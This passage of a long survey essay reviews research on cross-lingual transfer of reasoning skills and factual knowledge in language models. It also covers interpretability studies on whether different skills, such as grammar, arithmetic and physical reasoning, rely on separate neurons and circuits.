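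Hu, Liu and colleagues therefore built multiple-choice problems that require no outside facts. In the arithmetic problems, the model applies a named operation to two numbers. In the symbolic ones, it edits a list of words, for instance by swapping the second and fifth words and then deleting the second. The logic problems use invented names. For example, given "Alex is Aurora Vale" and "Everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta", the model must conclude that Alex is Omicron Delta. They used code to generate the problems from matching templates in ten languages, then fine-tuned four models with about 7 billion weights each on the English problems and tested them in the other nine languages. They allowed the models to output only the listed options, so answer format can't explain the results, as it could in many of the earlier experiments.

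Let $C_s$ be the set of questions a model answers correctly in the source language, $C_t$ the set it answers correctly in the target language, and $A_r$ the accuracy of random guessing. The cross-lingual transfer ratio is

$$\text{XLTR}=\frac{|C_s\cap C_t|\,/\,|C_s|-A_r}{1-A_r}.$$

If a model answers 80 four-option questions correctly in English and 74 of those correctly in German, the overlap is 74 ÷ 80 = 0.925, and the ratio is (0.925 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 90%.

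For seven of the nine languages, the ratio was often above 90% and sometimes close to 100%. The weakest languages differed between models. Llama 2 did badly in Arabic and Hebrew, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did badly in German and Hebrew. German is a widely used language, so the likely cause is how well each model had learned the language. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with extra training in Hebrew had ratios above 95%, which supports this explanation. The language used for fine-tuning mattered little. Llama 2 had about the same ratios whether it was trained on the problems in Arabic, Hebrew, German or Chinese.

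The researchers then used an existing set of yes-or-no questions, each paired with the facts needed to answer it. They gave the models all of the facts, two, one or none. The ratio was lower when they supplied fewer facts and the models had to recall more.

Part of that fall may come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the yes-or-no questions in both languages and guesses the rest. It will answer 75% of the questions correctly in English and 62.5% correctly in both languages, which gives an overlap of 0.833 and a ratio of 67%. Its knowledge is identical in the two languages, but the guesses make transfer look incomplete. The model presumably guesses more when facts are withheld. Other experiments confirm that facts often fail to carry over, but this experiment may exaggerate the contrast with reasoning.

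### A better measure, and newer models

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, criticise a closely related measure because it too rises with accuracy in the source language even when transfer stays the same. They also distrust the gap between a model's scores in two languages. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of examination questions in English and 28 other languages, the gap was 2.7 points for Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 for the largest, largely because the smallest model did badly in English too.

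They instead ask each question ten times in each language. If $s$ is the share of correct answers to a question in the source language and $t$ is the average share in the other languages, their score is the slope $m$ of the line $t=ms$ that best fits all the questions. A slope of 1 means perfect transfer. The smallest Gemma model scored 0.58 and the largest 0.77, so by this measure transfer improved with size.

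The slope can understate transfer when a model is very weak. A model that guessed among ten options would have the same 0.1 chance of success on every question in every language. But with only ten attempts per question, luck would make some questions look easier in English, and the slope would be about 0.53. The smallest model may therefore transfer better than its score suggests, which would fit the researchers' conclusion that transfer in small models isn't broken.

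Across 20 models, accuracy in the source language accounted for more than 94% of the variation in accuracy in the other languages on each of three benchmarks. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that recent models have nearly solved transfer on MMLU-ProX-Lite and on a corrected set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Their results broadly confirm what Hu, Liu and colleagues found with artificial problems and extend it to realistic ones.

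### Understanding the question

Large gaps remain for languages with little text. Reasoning models often write out their reasoning in English, even when the question is in another language. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such models fail to understand the question, fail to reason about it or fail to express the answer.

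To test understanding, they inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. To test expression, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of from the final response. The table shows how the translation changed the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, in per cent, on the easiest and hardest mathematics problems they used:

| Language of question | Easy: without → with translation | Hard: without → with translation |
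|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 → 95.2 | 53.9 → 54.9 |
| German | 88.0 → 89.6 | 51.2 → 51.2 |
| Japanese | 85.3 → 91.5 | 50.1 → 52.5 |
| Bengali | 83.2 → 94.4 | 44.8 → 49.1 |
| Telugu | 69.9 → 87.7 | 40.8 → 50.1 |
| Swahili | 29.3 → 88.0 | 28.8 → 50.4 |

On the easy problems, scores in Swahili were 67.2 points lower than in English. Kang and colleagues attribute 87% of this gap to understanding, 10% to reasoning and 3% to expression. Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations into English correlated at 0.95 with its relative accuracy on these problems.

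Kang and colleagues applied this finding by training a detector to spot questions the model had misunderstood and translating only those, about 20% of the total. Average accuracy on the easy problems rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% they got by translating every question.

But once the model has the English text, it is solving an English problem. The experiment shows that the model can reason about a question asked in Swahili, but it doesn't test whether the model can reason in Swahili. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) compares reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. English generally gave more correct answers, and its advantage was larger for languages with less text. Either the skill is partly tied to English, or a model makes more mistakes when it writes every step in a language it knows poorly.

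Accuracy scores may also miss differences in how models reach their answers. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from about 80% in languages with plenty of text to 70% in those with little, while the agreement between a model's written reasoning and its answer fell by more than half. The paper suggests that models may learn different strategies in different languages. However, the questions came from a test that covers a lot of factual knowledge, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its answer.

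How well skills transfer between languages depends on the training method, as it does between subjects. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that RL improves reasoning in untrained languages more than SFT does, which agrees with Huan and colleagues' results on other kinds of task. RL on non-English problems also worked better than RL on English ones. If models had a single reasoning skill that worked most naturally in English, training on English problems should have worked at least as well.

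### Shared parts inside the network

If the same skill serves several languages, the same parts of the network should be at work in each. Hu, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons, the individual units of the network, responded strongly. If $S^l$ is the set of active neurons for language $l$ and $n$ is the number of languages, the overlap is

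$$\text{overlap}=\frac{n\times|\text{neurons active in every language}|}{\sum_l |S^l|}.$$

If three languages each had 100 active neurons, and 30 of those were active in all three, the overlap would be 3 × 30 ÷ 300 = 0.3. The overlap was larger for problems that required only reasoning than for questions that required recall, especially in the middle and upper layers.

That is suggestive, but some of the extra overlap may come from the text looking similar across languages. The reasoning problems came from matching templates and contained the same digits and option letters in every language, while the recall questions were ordinary sentences. A fairer comparison would put the recall questions into equally rigid templates.

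Overlap also can't show that the shared neurons produce the answer. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and watch the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while separate features represented which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the right language, which showed that the shared features helped to cause the answer.

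This is better evidence than overlap, but it concerns a one-word answer in three languages with abundant text, so it doesn't show that a long mathematical argument uses the same features in Swahili as in English. Studies also disagree on where in the network languages converge. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which examines how models represent the difficulty of a problem, finds that these representations agree most closely across languages in a narrow band of earlier layers and diverge in later ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues found the difference between reasoning and recall mainly in later layers. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

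### The same skill or a general one?

Even complete transfer between languages wouldn't show that a model has a general ability. A sum in Russian and the same sum in English share almost everything except the words, so Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements also predicts that practice on one should help with the other. A stronger test would compare how much training on a task in one language helps with the same task in another language and with a different task.

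*Donors and Recipients* (2025) fine-tuned several families of open models on one task in one language and tested them on other combinations of task and language. Training on a task reliably improved performance on the same task in other languages, but it often made the models worse at other tasks. This is more consistent with a model having many separate skills, each usable in several languages, than with it having one general ability.

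## Why is a fact learned in one language often unavailable in another?

Many Germans know that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt. A language model asked in German who Pitt's German voice actor is will probably name Meister, but the same model asked in Korean may name someone else. Methods of reasoning carry over fairly well between widely used languages, but facts like this one often don't.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, called the problem a crosslingual knowledge barrier. They took MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and put the question and each option into a language chosen at random from five European ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%. Some such drops come from a bias against an option in a different language from the rest. Models did worst when only the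 correct option was in a foreign language, and did better than on the all-English test when only a wrong option was.

Their other tests avoid this problem. They fine-tuned models on English text about Harry Potter or about 200 invented authors, then asked questions about it in five languages. The models answered best in English before and after training.

As a partial remedy, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text that switched language every few words or every sentence. With switches every few words, Llama 3 8B's score on the mixed-language questions rose from 48.6% to 50.9%. It scored 60.5% in English, so the training closed about a fifth of the gap. Similar training also raised scores on a Harry Potter quiz, although the training text apparently contained nothing about Harry Potter. The training must have made facts the models had already learned easier to retrieve.

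### Facts with a home language

In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from facts that are well known in only one of 12 languages. They used Wikipedia articles with at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added missing context, such as specifying that a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* referred to the Israeli version. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

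A model gets credit for a correct answer in Korean only if it also answers the question correctly in the original language. The overall score is the share of all questions that earn this credit. The transfer score is the share among only the questions that the model answers correctly in the original language. Hu, Liu and colleagues used the same ratio for reasoning, but corrected it for guessing.

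The overall score is therefore the transfer score multiplied by accuracy in the original language. Dividing one by the other gives the last column of this table, in which all figures are percentages:

| Model | Overall | Transfer | Accuracy in original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
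| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 9 |

The best models of early 2025 transferred about two thirds of the facts they could recall in one language to another. In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer rose quickly with size up to 14 billion weights, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 points. Overall scores kept rising because the larger models could recall more facts in the original language.

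In June 2026, Bajpai and colleagues reported transfer scores of 53.5% for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model with 20 billion weights and 61% for the version with 120 billion. These scores are only roughly comparable with those in the table because the judges were different. Bajpai and colleagues criticise this measure because it rises with accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in German and half the time in Korean. It has lost nothing in transfer, but its expected transfer score is only 50%, because half of the time that its German answer is correct, its Korean answer will be wrong. On their corrected score, both GPT-OSS models get about 0.82, so the larger model's higher transfer score reflects greater accuracy rather than better transfer.

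ECLeKTic can also make transfer look better than it is. A fact that is missing from the Korean Wikipedia may be on a Korean film site, and a model trained on that site can answer in Korean without any transfer. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume such exposure is rare. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can't check.

### Taking facts out of the training data

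Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by controlling what a model reads in each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained an English model with 572 million weights on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen subjects, such as Albert Einstein. The model could have learned from English text that Einstein died in Princeton, but it never saw his name in Persian.

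To test 500 facts about these subjects, they put five possible answers into Persian sentences and checked which one the model considered most probable. The wrong answers were plausible, such as other cities in the region that a person's name suggests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Persian, for all the facts and for those the model also got right in English:

| Persian training text | All facts | Facts known in English |
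|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0 | 48.9 |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.6 |

In the strictest version, the transfer score was 39.9%. Oji and colleagues use a baseline of 26.0%, which is the English model's score on all 500 facts. On the facts it knew in English, that model scored 27.5%, so transfer added about 12 points. The complete Persian text added 32 points, so about two fifths of that gain remained without any Persian mention of the subject. The model still got three in five of these facts wrong.

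The other versions show why comparing finished models can mislead. When the researchers deleted only the sentences that named both Einstein and Princeton, the score was still 48.9%, probably because the model learned the connection from neighbouring sentences. Without the stricter version, they might have attributed the whole score to transfer from English. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text didn't lower the score, so having less Persian text can't explain the drop.

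Transfer depended on how often a fact's subject appeared in English text. It was minimal for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 46 to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, had a transfer score of only 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for the rest. But the model got only about 24 of the Persian facts right in English, so that score represents about six correct answers.

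The deletions may also have made the test too strict. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script may fail to recognise it, even if it could otherwise recall where he died. Oji and colleagues tried putting the names back in neutral filler sentences, but overall accuracy in Persian fell further, to 28.0%. The filler did not connect the Persian names with the English ones, and they suspect it led the model to represent each subject separately in Persian, with no facts attached. They tested only one language pair and one model size, so the amount of transfer may differ for others.

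### Missing facts and unsteady answers

A wrong answer in Korean may mean that the fact is unavailable in Korean, or only that the model is less sure of it. To distinguish the two, *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked models each question ten times. The answers should scatter around the correct one if the model is merely unsure, but be largely unrelated to it if the fact is unavailable.

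One ECLeKTic question is when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation, was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages, its answers varied widely but centred on about the same year. Piratla and colleagues estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions follow this pattern. Combining several answers to each question raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

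The 90% may be too high because the calculation averages the answers from all eleven other languages before comparing them with the original. If a model always gave one wrong year in Hebrew and a different one in Korean, the errors could cancel out. Plausible guesses can also average close to the truth. A model that knew only that Kreeda Bharti was a modern Indian organisation would probably guess years in the late twentieth century.

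Hints provide more direct evidence that a model can store a fact but fail to recall it. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0% when the prompt named the original language. A language's name reveals little about the answer, so the model must already have stored some of the facts it failed to recall without the hint.

### Names in another script

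Facts transfer most easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it had learned in German to Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. It transferred only 23.5% of facts from Portuguese to Japanese. The name Tobias Meister looks the same in German and Indonesian, but in Japanese it becomes something like "tobiasu maisutā", written in Japanese characters.

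Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tried to isolate the effect of script in five reasoning models. They used ECLeKTic and a similar set of questions about local knowledge, and adjusted for each model's ability, the question's original language and how well the model read the language it was asked in. After these adjustments, accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points lower when the original language and the language of the prompt used different scripts. Once they accounted for script, sharing a language family made no significant difference. The unadjusted gap on ECLeKTic was only 6 to 7 points in the three models for which they report it, so the larger estimate depends on the adjustments.

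Part of the difficulty is recognising names. Bandarkar and colleagues started a model's reasoning with the main name in the question, spelled as in the original language. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the two languages used different scripts and by 0.5 points when they used the same one.

Bandarkar and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how translation might have changed a name. One of them, Qwen3-30B, improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic, and from 15.1% to 16.3% on its non-Latin part. They suggest that a large part of the script gap could be fixed with little effort, but a gain of about one point is weak support for that.

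### Working in separate languages

A fact learned in one language might also be unavailable in another because the model processes each language separately. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) looked for this separation in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. For a question in Hindi, for example, it shows whether a middle layer gives higher probability to the Hindi or the English wording of the answers.

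The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers and returned to the language of the question near the end. The larger models were more likely to favour the language of the question throughout the later layers. They were also more accurate, but only a little more consistent in the order in which they ranked the answers to a question across languages.

Models tended to be less consistent in languages where their middle layers favoured English less. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because a lack of training text in a language may lead to both. On a reading test, it also weakened from −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model to zero in the largest, though on a common-sense test it was −0.9 at every size.

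Lim and colleagues tested the effect of processing languages separately by changing models' internal activity. They measured the average difference between a model's activity on English questions and on the same questions in another language, then added that difference while the model processed new questions. Small models became more accurate and more consistent with their answers in English. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction made them worse. The effect was weaker in large models, which process languages most separately, so separate processing explains less about those models. The tests covered reading and common sense as well as knowledge, so separate processing may cause inconsistency across tasks rather than a problem specific to facts.

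Models sometimes recall facts better in another language than in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, asked models about local facts from Chinese, Korean and Arabic tests, both in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78.1% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 67.6% in English. Telling it to think in Korean but answer in English raised the English score only to 69.3%. Some of the gap may come from the machine translation, which can garble names. But if many facts are easiest to recall in their original language, handling every question in English would make those facts harder to recall.

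### Two copies of English

Real languages differ in script, grammar and subject matter at once. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by training models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens.

They started with 2,048 invented facts that no model could already know. One was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote varied documents about each fact and inserted them into the pretraining data, aiming for 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. After training, they tested the models with multiple-choice questions. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures to a fact in languages A and B, accuracy in A is roughly

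$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B.$$

The score for transfer from B to A is $100\times\beta_B/\beta_A$. At 100%, reading a fact in B is as useful as reading it in A, and at 10%, ten documents in B are as useful as one in A. Gaber and colleagues average the scores for the two directions.

A model with 360 million weights trained on English and Arabic scored 0.9%, meaning that about 110 documents in the other language had the same effect as one in the language of the question. With 7 billion weights, the score was 5.9%.

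For the two copies of English, they doubled the vocabulary and gave every token a second number. Suppose the original vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and one document contains the sentence "Cultramive sells silver bicycles". The model might read it as follows:

| | Cult | ram | ive | sells | silver | bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 212 | 87 | 45 | 530 | 618 | 904 |
| Second copy | 1,212 | 1,087 | 1,045 | 1,530 | 1,618 | 1,904 |

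The model receives only the numbers, not the letters. If it is trained on the fact about Cultramive only in the first copy, it can use that fact in the second only if it has learned that 530 and 1,530 mean the same thing, and likewise for the other pairs.

The model did not learn which tokens corresponded across the copies of English. It scored −2.6%, and a version with 7 billion weights scored −1.5%. Gaber and colleagues treat small negative scores as noise around zero. The relationships among tokens were similar in each copy, but without matching the tokens, the model had in effect learned English twice.

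Some facts did transfer between languages when the researchers linked matching tokens. The score was 8.6% when matching tokens had to share 20% of their internal representation, and 82.7% when they had to share half. It was 78.6% when the tokens started out identical but could then change separately, so training partly undid the match.

The two copies are an extreme case, because real multilingual text can contain shared numerals, familiar names and translations that link the languages. To test whether tokens also matter for real languages, Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic version of the example would read roughly "sells Cultramive bicycles silver".

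This raised the English–Arabic score 14-fold, from 0.9% to 12.6%, which means that one document in the language of the question was worth about eight in the other. For English and Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. In a model with 7 billion weights, the English–Arabic score only doubled, from 5.9% to 12.5%, so much of the 14-fold increase is due to the very low starting score.

The meaning of the shared tokens was essential. Using a shuffled dictionary to replace Arabic words with unrelated English ones gave a score of 3.0%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%.

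Most of the gap remained even with the correct dictionary. Gaber and colleagues suspect that flaws in the dictionary, real differences between the languages, and words missing from the dictionary, such as names, all contribute. For example, if an Arabic document spells Cultramive in Arabic letters, the dictionary has no entry for it, and the program converts it letter by letter into something like "kwltrAmAyf". The model then has to recognise the company under another spelling.

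### Do the causes compete or combine?

Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help, which suggests that script itself is not the barrier. The result fits better with the explanation from Longpre and colleagues that a common script helps because it lets languages share tokens. Arabic words in Latin letters would gain little from this, because they mostly break into fragments that mean nothing in English. If this explanation is right, different scripts and separate vocabularies are largely the same cause.

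Separate processing may result partly from learning different tokens and facts for each language, since a model that does so benefits less from bringing the languages together in its middle layers. But the interventions in small models suggest that separate processing could also make recall worse in its own right. Nobody has yet traced both effects in one model.

The harder conflict is between the claim that most failures reflect only uncertainty and the finding that almost no facts transfer between languages during pretraining. The models may explain part of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 is much larger than those of Gaber and colleagues and has had further training. The frequency of a fact in the training data may also matter. At a transfer rate of 1%, five English documents stating a fact would have almost no effect in Arabic, but 100,000 would have about the same effect as 1,000 Arabic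 ones. Between these extremes, the model might learn the fact weakly and answer inconsistently. This fits the effect of English frequency in the Persian experiment, though the calculation is crude because each repetition of a fact teaches the model less than the one before.

A direct test would be to insert invented facts into the pretraining data of a much larger model and ask about each one many times in the other language. The facts would have transferred weakly if the answers centred on the truth, and not at all if the answers were no better than guesses.

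### Why skills carry over better than facts

When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant article in its original language, its overall score on ECLeKTic rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The model could read a fact in one language and answer in another almost perfectly, so its main problem was recall. In experiments by Gaber and colleagues, training on Arabic as well as English slightly improved prediction of English text, so something useful about language transferred even though hardly any facts did.

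One likely reason is that a fact depends on particular names, while a method works with many. A model that can compare two dates can do so for Mozart or Kreeda Bharti, and many languages write dates with the same digits. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would predict this difference.

But the contrast may also exaggerate how well skills transfer. Persian text contains plenty of arithmetic, so a model can learn to add from Persian as well as from English, but an obscure fact may appear in only one language. A model that is good at arithmetic in both languages could therefore have one shared skill or two learned separately. Researchers could find out which by deleting all arithmetic from the Persian text, as Oji and colleagues deleted Einstein, though this would be much harder because sums also appear in recipes, shop prices and football results.

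## Do different skills use the same parts of the network?

A model that does well in two domains may use one mechanism for both or a separate one for each. Test scores often can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can examine which parts of the network matter for each task. Very different tasks should depend on many of the same parts if ability is general, and on mostly different parts if it is a collection of separate skills. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long asked the same question about people.

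### Modules in the mind and brain

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of information. A module uses little information from the rest of the mind. For example, in a well-known illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that reasoning depended on more general systems, because a person deciding what to believe can draw on anything they know.

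The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby made the stronger claim that reasoning also consists largely of specialised mechanisms, which evolved to solve problems our ancestors often faced. Their best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many succeed when the rule is about who may take a benefit and the task is to look for cheats. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, though critics have proposed other explanations for the difference.

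Brain imaging has found several networks that respond to different kinds of thinking. One responds to language. Another, the multiple-demand network, responds to arithmetic, logic and computer code, among many other demanding tasks. A third responds when people reason about what others think or feel, and a fourth when they predict how physical objects will behave.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that language and thought are separable. The brain's language network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a computer program. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

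Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence, which covers grammar and knowledge of words, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things such as plan a trip. They suggested that a model would need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do. In 2024 they judged models to be fluent but unreliable at reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since, but a model that reasons well could still have separate mechanisms for language and reasoning.

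### Finding the neurons behind a sum

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such a division in six dense models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Dense models don't have the built-in experts whose routing Zhao and colleagues recorded. The researchers gave the models 46 tasks in four domains that correspond to the four brain networks. The formal reasoning domain included arithmetic, logic and code.

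Each task consists of pairs of very similar problems with different answers. In a language task, "the actresses" requires "stand" and "the actress" requires "stands". In a social task, Ali wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other, and the model must say how he feels. The researchers included a task only if the model got both answers right in at least 60% of the pairs, and they kept only those pairs.

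To test whether a neuron helps a model answer 86 + 15, researchers can run the model on that sum, replace the neuron's activity with its activity on 86 + 16, and see how far the answer moves from 101 towards 102. But the models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons of the type that Han and colleagues studied, so testing each one on every problem would take too long.

They therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every replacement at once. Let $a_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$ on the first sum and $a'_i$ its activity on the second. Let $M$ be the model's preference for 101 over 102, measured as the difference between the scores it gives them before converting scores into probabilities. The neuron's attribution is

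$$s_i=(a_i-a'_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}.$$

The first factor is how much the neuron's activity differs between the two sums. The second is how much the preference for 101 changes with a small change in that activity. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to choosing 101. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Effect on preference per unit | Attribution |
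|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only neuron A gets a positive score, because it responds to the difference between the sums and affects the answer. Neuron B affects the answer but is equally active for both sums, perhaps because it represents the fact that this is an addition problem. Neuron C responds to the difference but doesn't affect the answer.

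Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples in a task and kept the top 0.1%, which gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons kept for both tasks by the number kept for at least one.

### Four groups of tasks

Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the lists are equally long, this means two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons if they were in the same domain and about 6% if they were not.

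The researchers then tested whether the neurons on one task's list mattered for other tasks. They disabled them by giving them the activity they would have had on the alternative version of the problem. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. The table gives the results for each domain:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains |
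|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

About two thirds of the same-domain pairs are in formal reasoning, so the overall averages mostly describe that domain. If each domain had equal weight, the average overlap would be about 11% and the average accuracy loss 19 points. The difference in accuracy loss for social reasoning was not statistically significant, although the difference in overlap was.

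Some of the formal reasoning tasks are close variants, such as one that asks for 132 − 129 in digits and another that asks for a similar sum in words. But arithmetic and code also shared substantially more neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains. When an algorithm sorted the 46 tasks into four groups using only their neuron overlaps, the groups matched the researchers' domains fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Mathematics and code therefore seem to be grouped together in these models, as they are in the human brain.

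Han and colleagues asked a Qwen model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled the language neurons, the model still got the physics right but made mistakes such as "entangment". When they disabled the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. A single example proves little, but this one resembles the pattern in people with aphasia.

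The comparison with brain damage is imperfect, though, because damage silences part of the brain, whereas Han and colleagues gave neurons misleading activity that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. When they set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B instead, performance within formal reasoning fell by only 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 with misleading activity. Performance within language fell by 8.5 points, compared with 19.6. Neurons in one domain still mattered more to that domain than to others, but the model mostly worked without them, so other parts of the network can probably do much of the same work.

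### What the GPT-2 comparison rules out

The tasks in each domain also use similar words. For instance, physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. So the four groups may reflect what the problems are about rather than how the models solve them.

To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, an older model with 124 million weights. It got both versions of a language problem right 77% of the time, but only 3 to 9% of the time in the three reasoning domains, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

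This shows that the tasks and method don't produce four groups in every model. It doesn't rule out grouping by topic in larger models, because GPT-2 differs from them in more than reasoning ability. It is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller and may also represent the topics less clearly. A better comparison would be a large model that represents the problems well but cannot solve them, though such a model may be hard to find.

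The researchers also sorted the tasks by the meaning of their sentences, which gave a score of 0.39, well below the 0.78 for neuron overlap. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers adjusted for similarity in meaning, but the effect was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 when they adjusted for shared words alone. Part of the grouping therefore seems to come from topic.

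Another part of the overlap may come from the form of the tasks. In seven of the nine physical tasks, the model gets two labelled examples and has to label a third case, for instance as "floats" or "sinks". Three of the social tasks have the same form. A model could use the same neurons to match a case to a label whether the labels are about physics or morals. This might explain why physical tasks shared the most neurons with other domains.

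### Why specialise?

Brains may have specialised networks partly because using fewer neurons for each task saves energy. Training a language model doesn't penalise active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. They suggest that specialisation prevents interference. If the same neurons handled both grammar and physics, a change that improved one might damage the other.

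The similarity between brains and models has been compared to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about physics, feelings and code in different places. Models may have picked up some of their divisions from how that text is organised, which would make brains and models less independent of each other than bats and birds are.

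### Grammar and arithmetic

Grammar and arithmetic are worth comparing in more detail because both have nested structure. In (2 × 3) + 1, the multiplication forms a unit inside the larger expression, much as "cute cat" forms a unit inside "cute cat sleeps". Studies of people have produced mixed evidence on whether the brain handles both in the same way. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites evidence that some patients with severely impaired grammar can still do calculations with nested structure, but it also cites an experiment in which processing the structure of one kind of expression affected processing of the other.

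Researchers looked for shared circuits in five models, each with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. A circuit is the small set of network components that produces a model's behaviour on a task. The researchers scored the connections between attention heads and other components with a method similar to attribution patching, and kept the highest-scoring 2.5% for each task.

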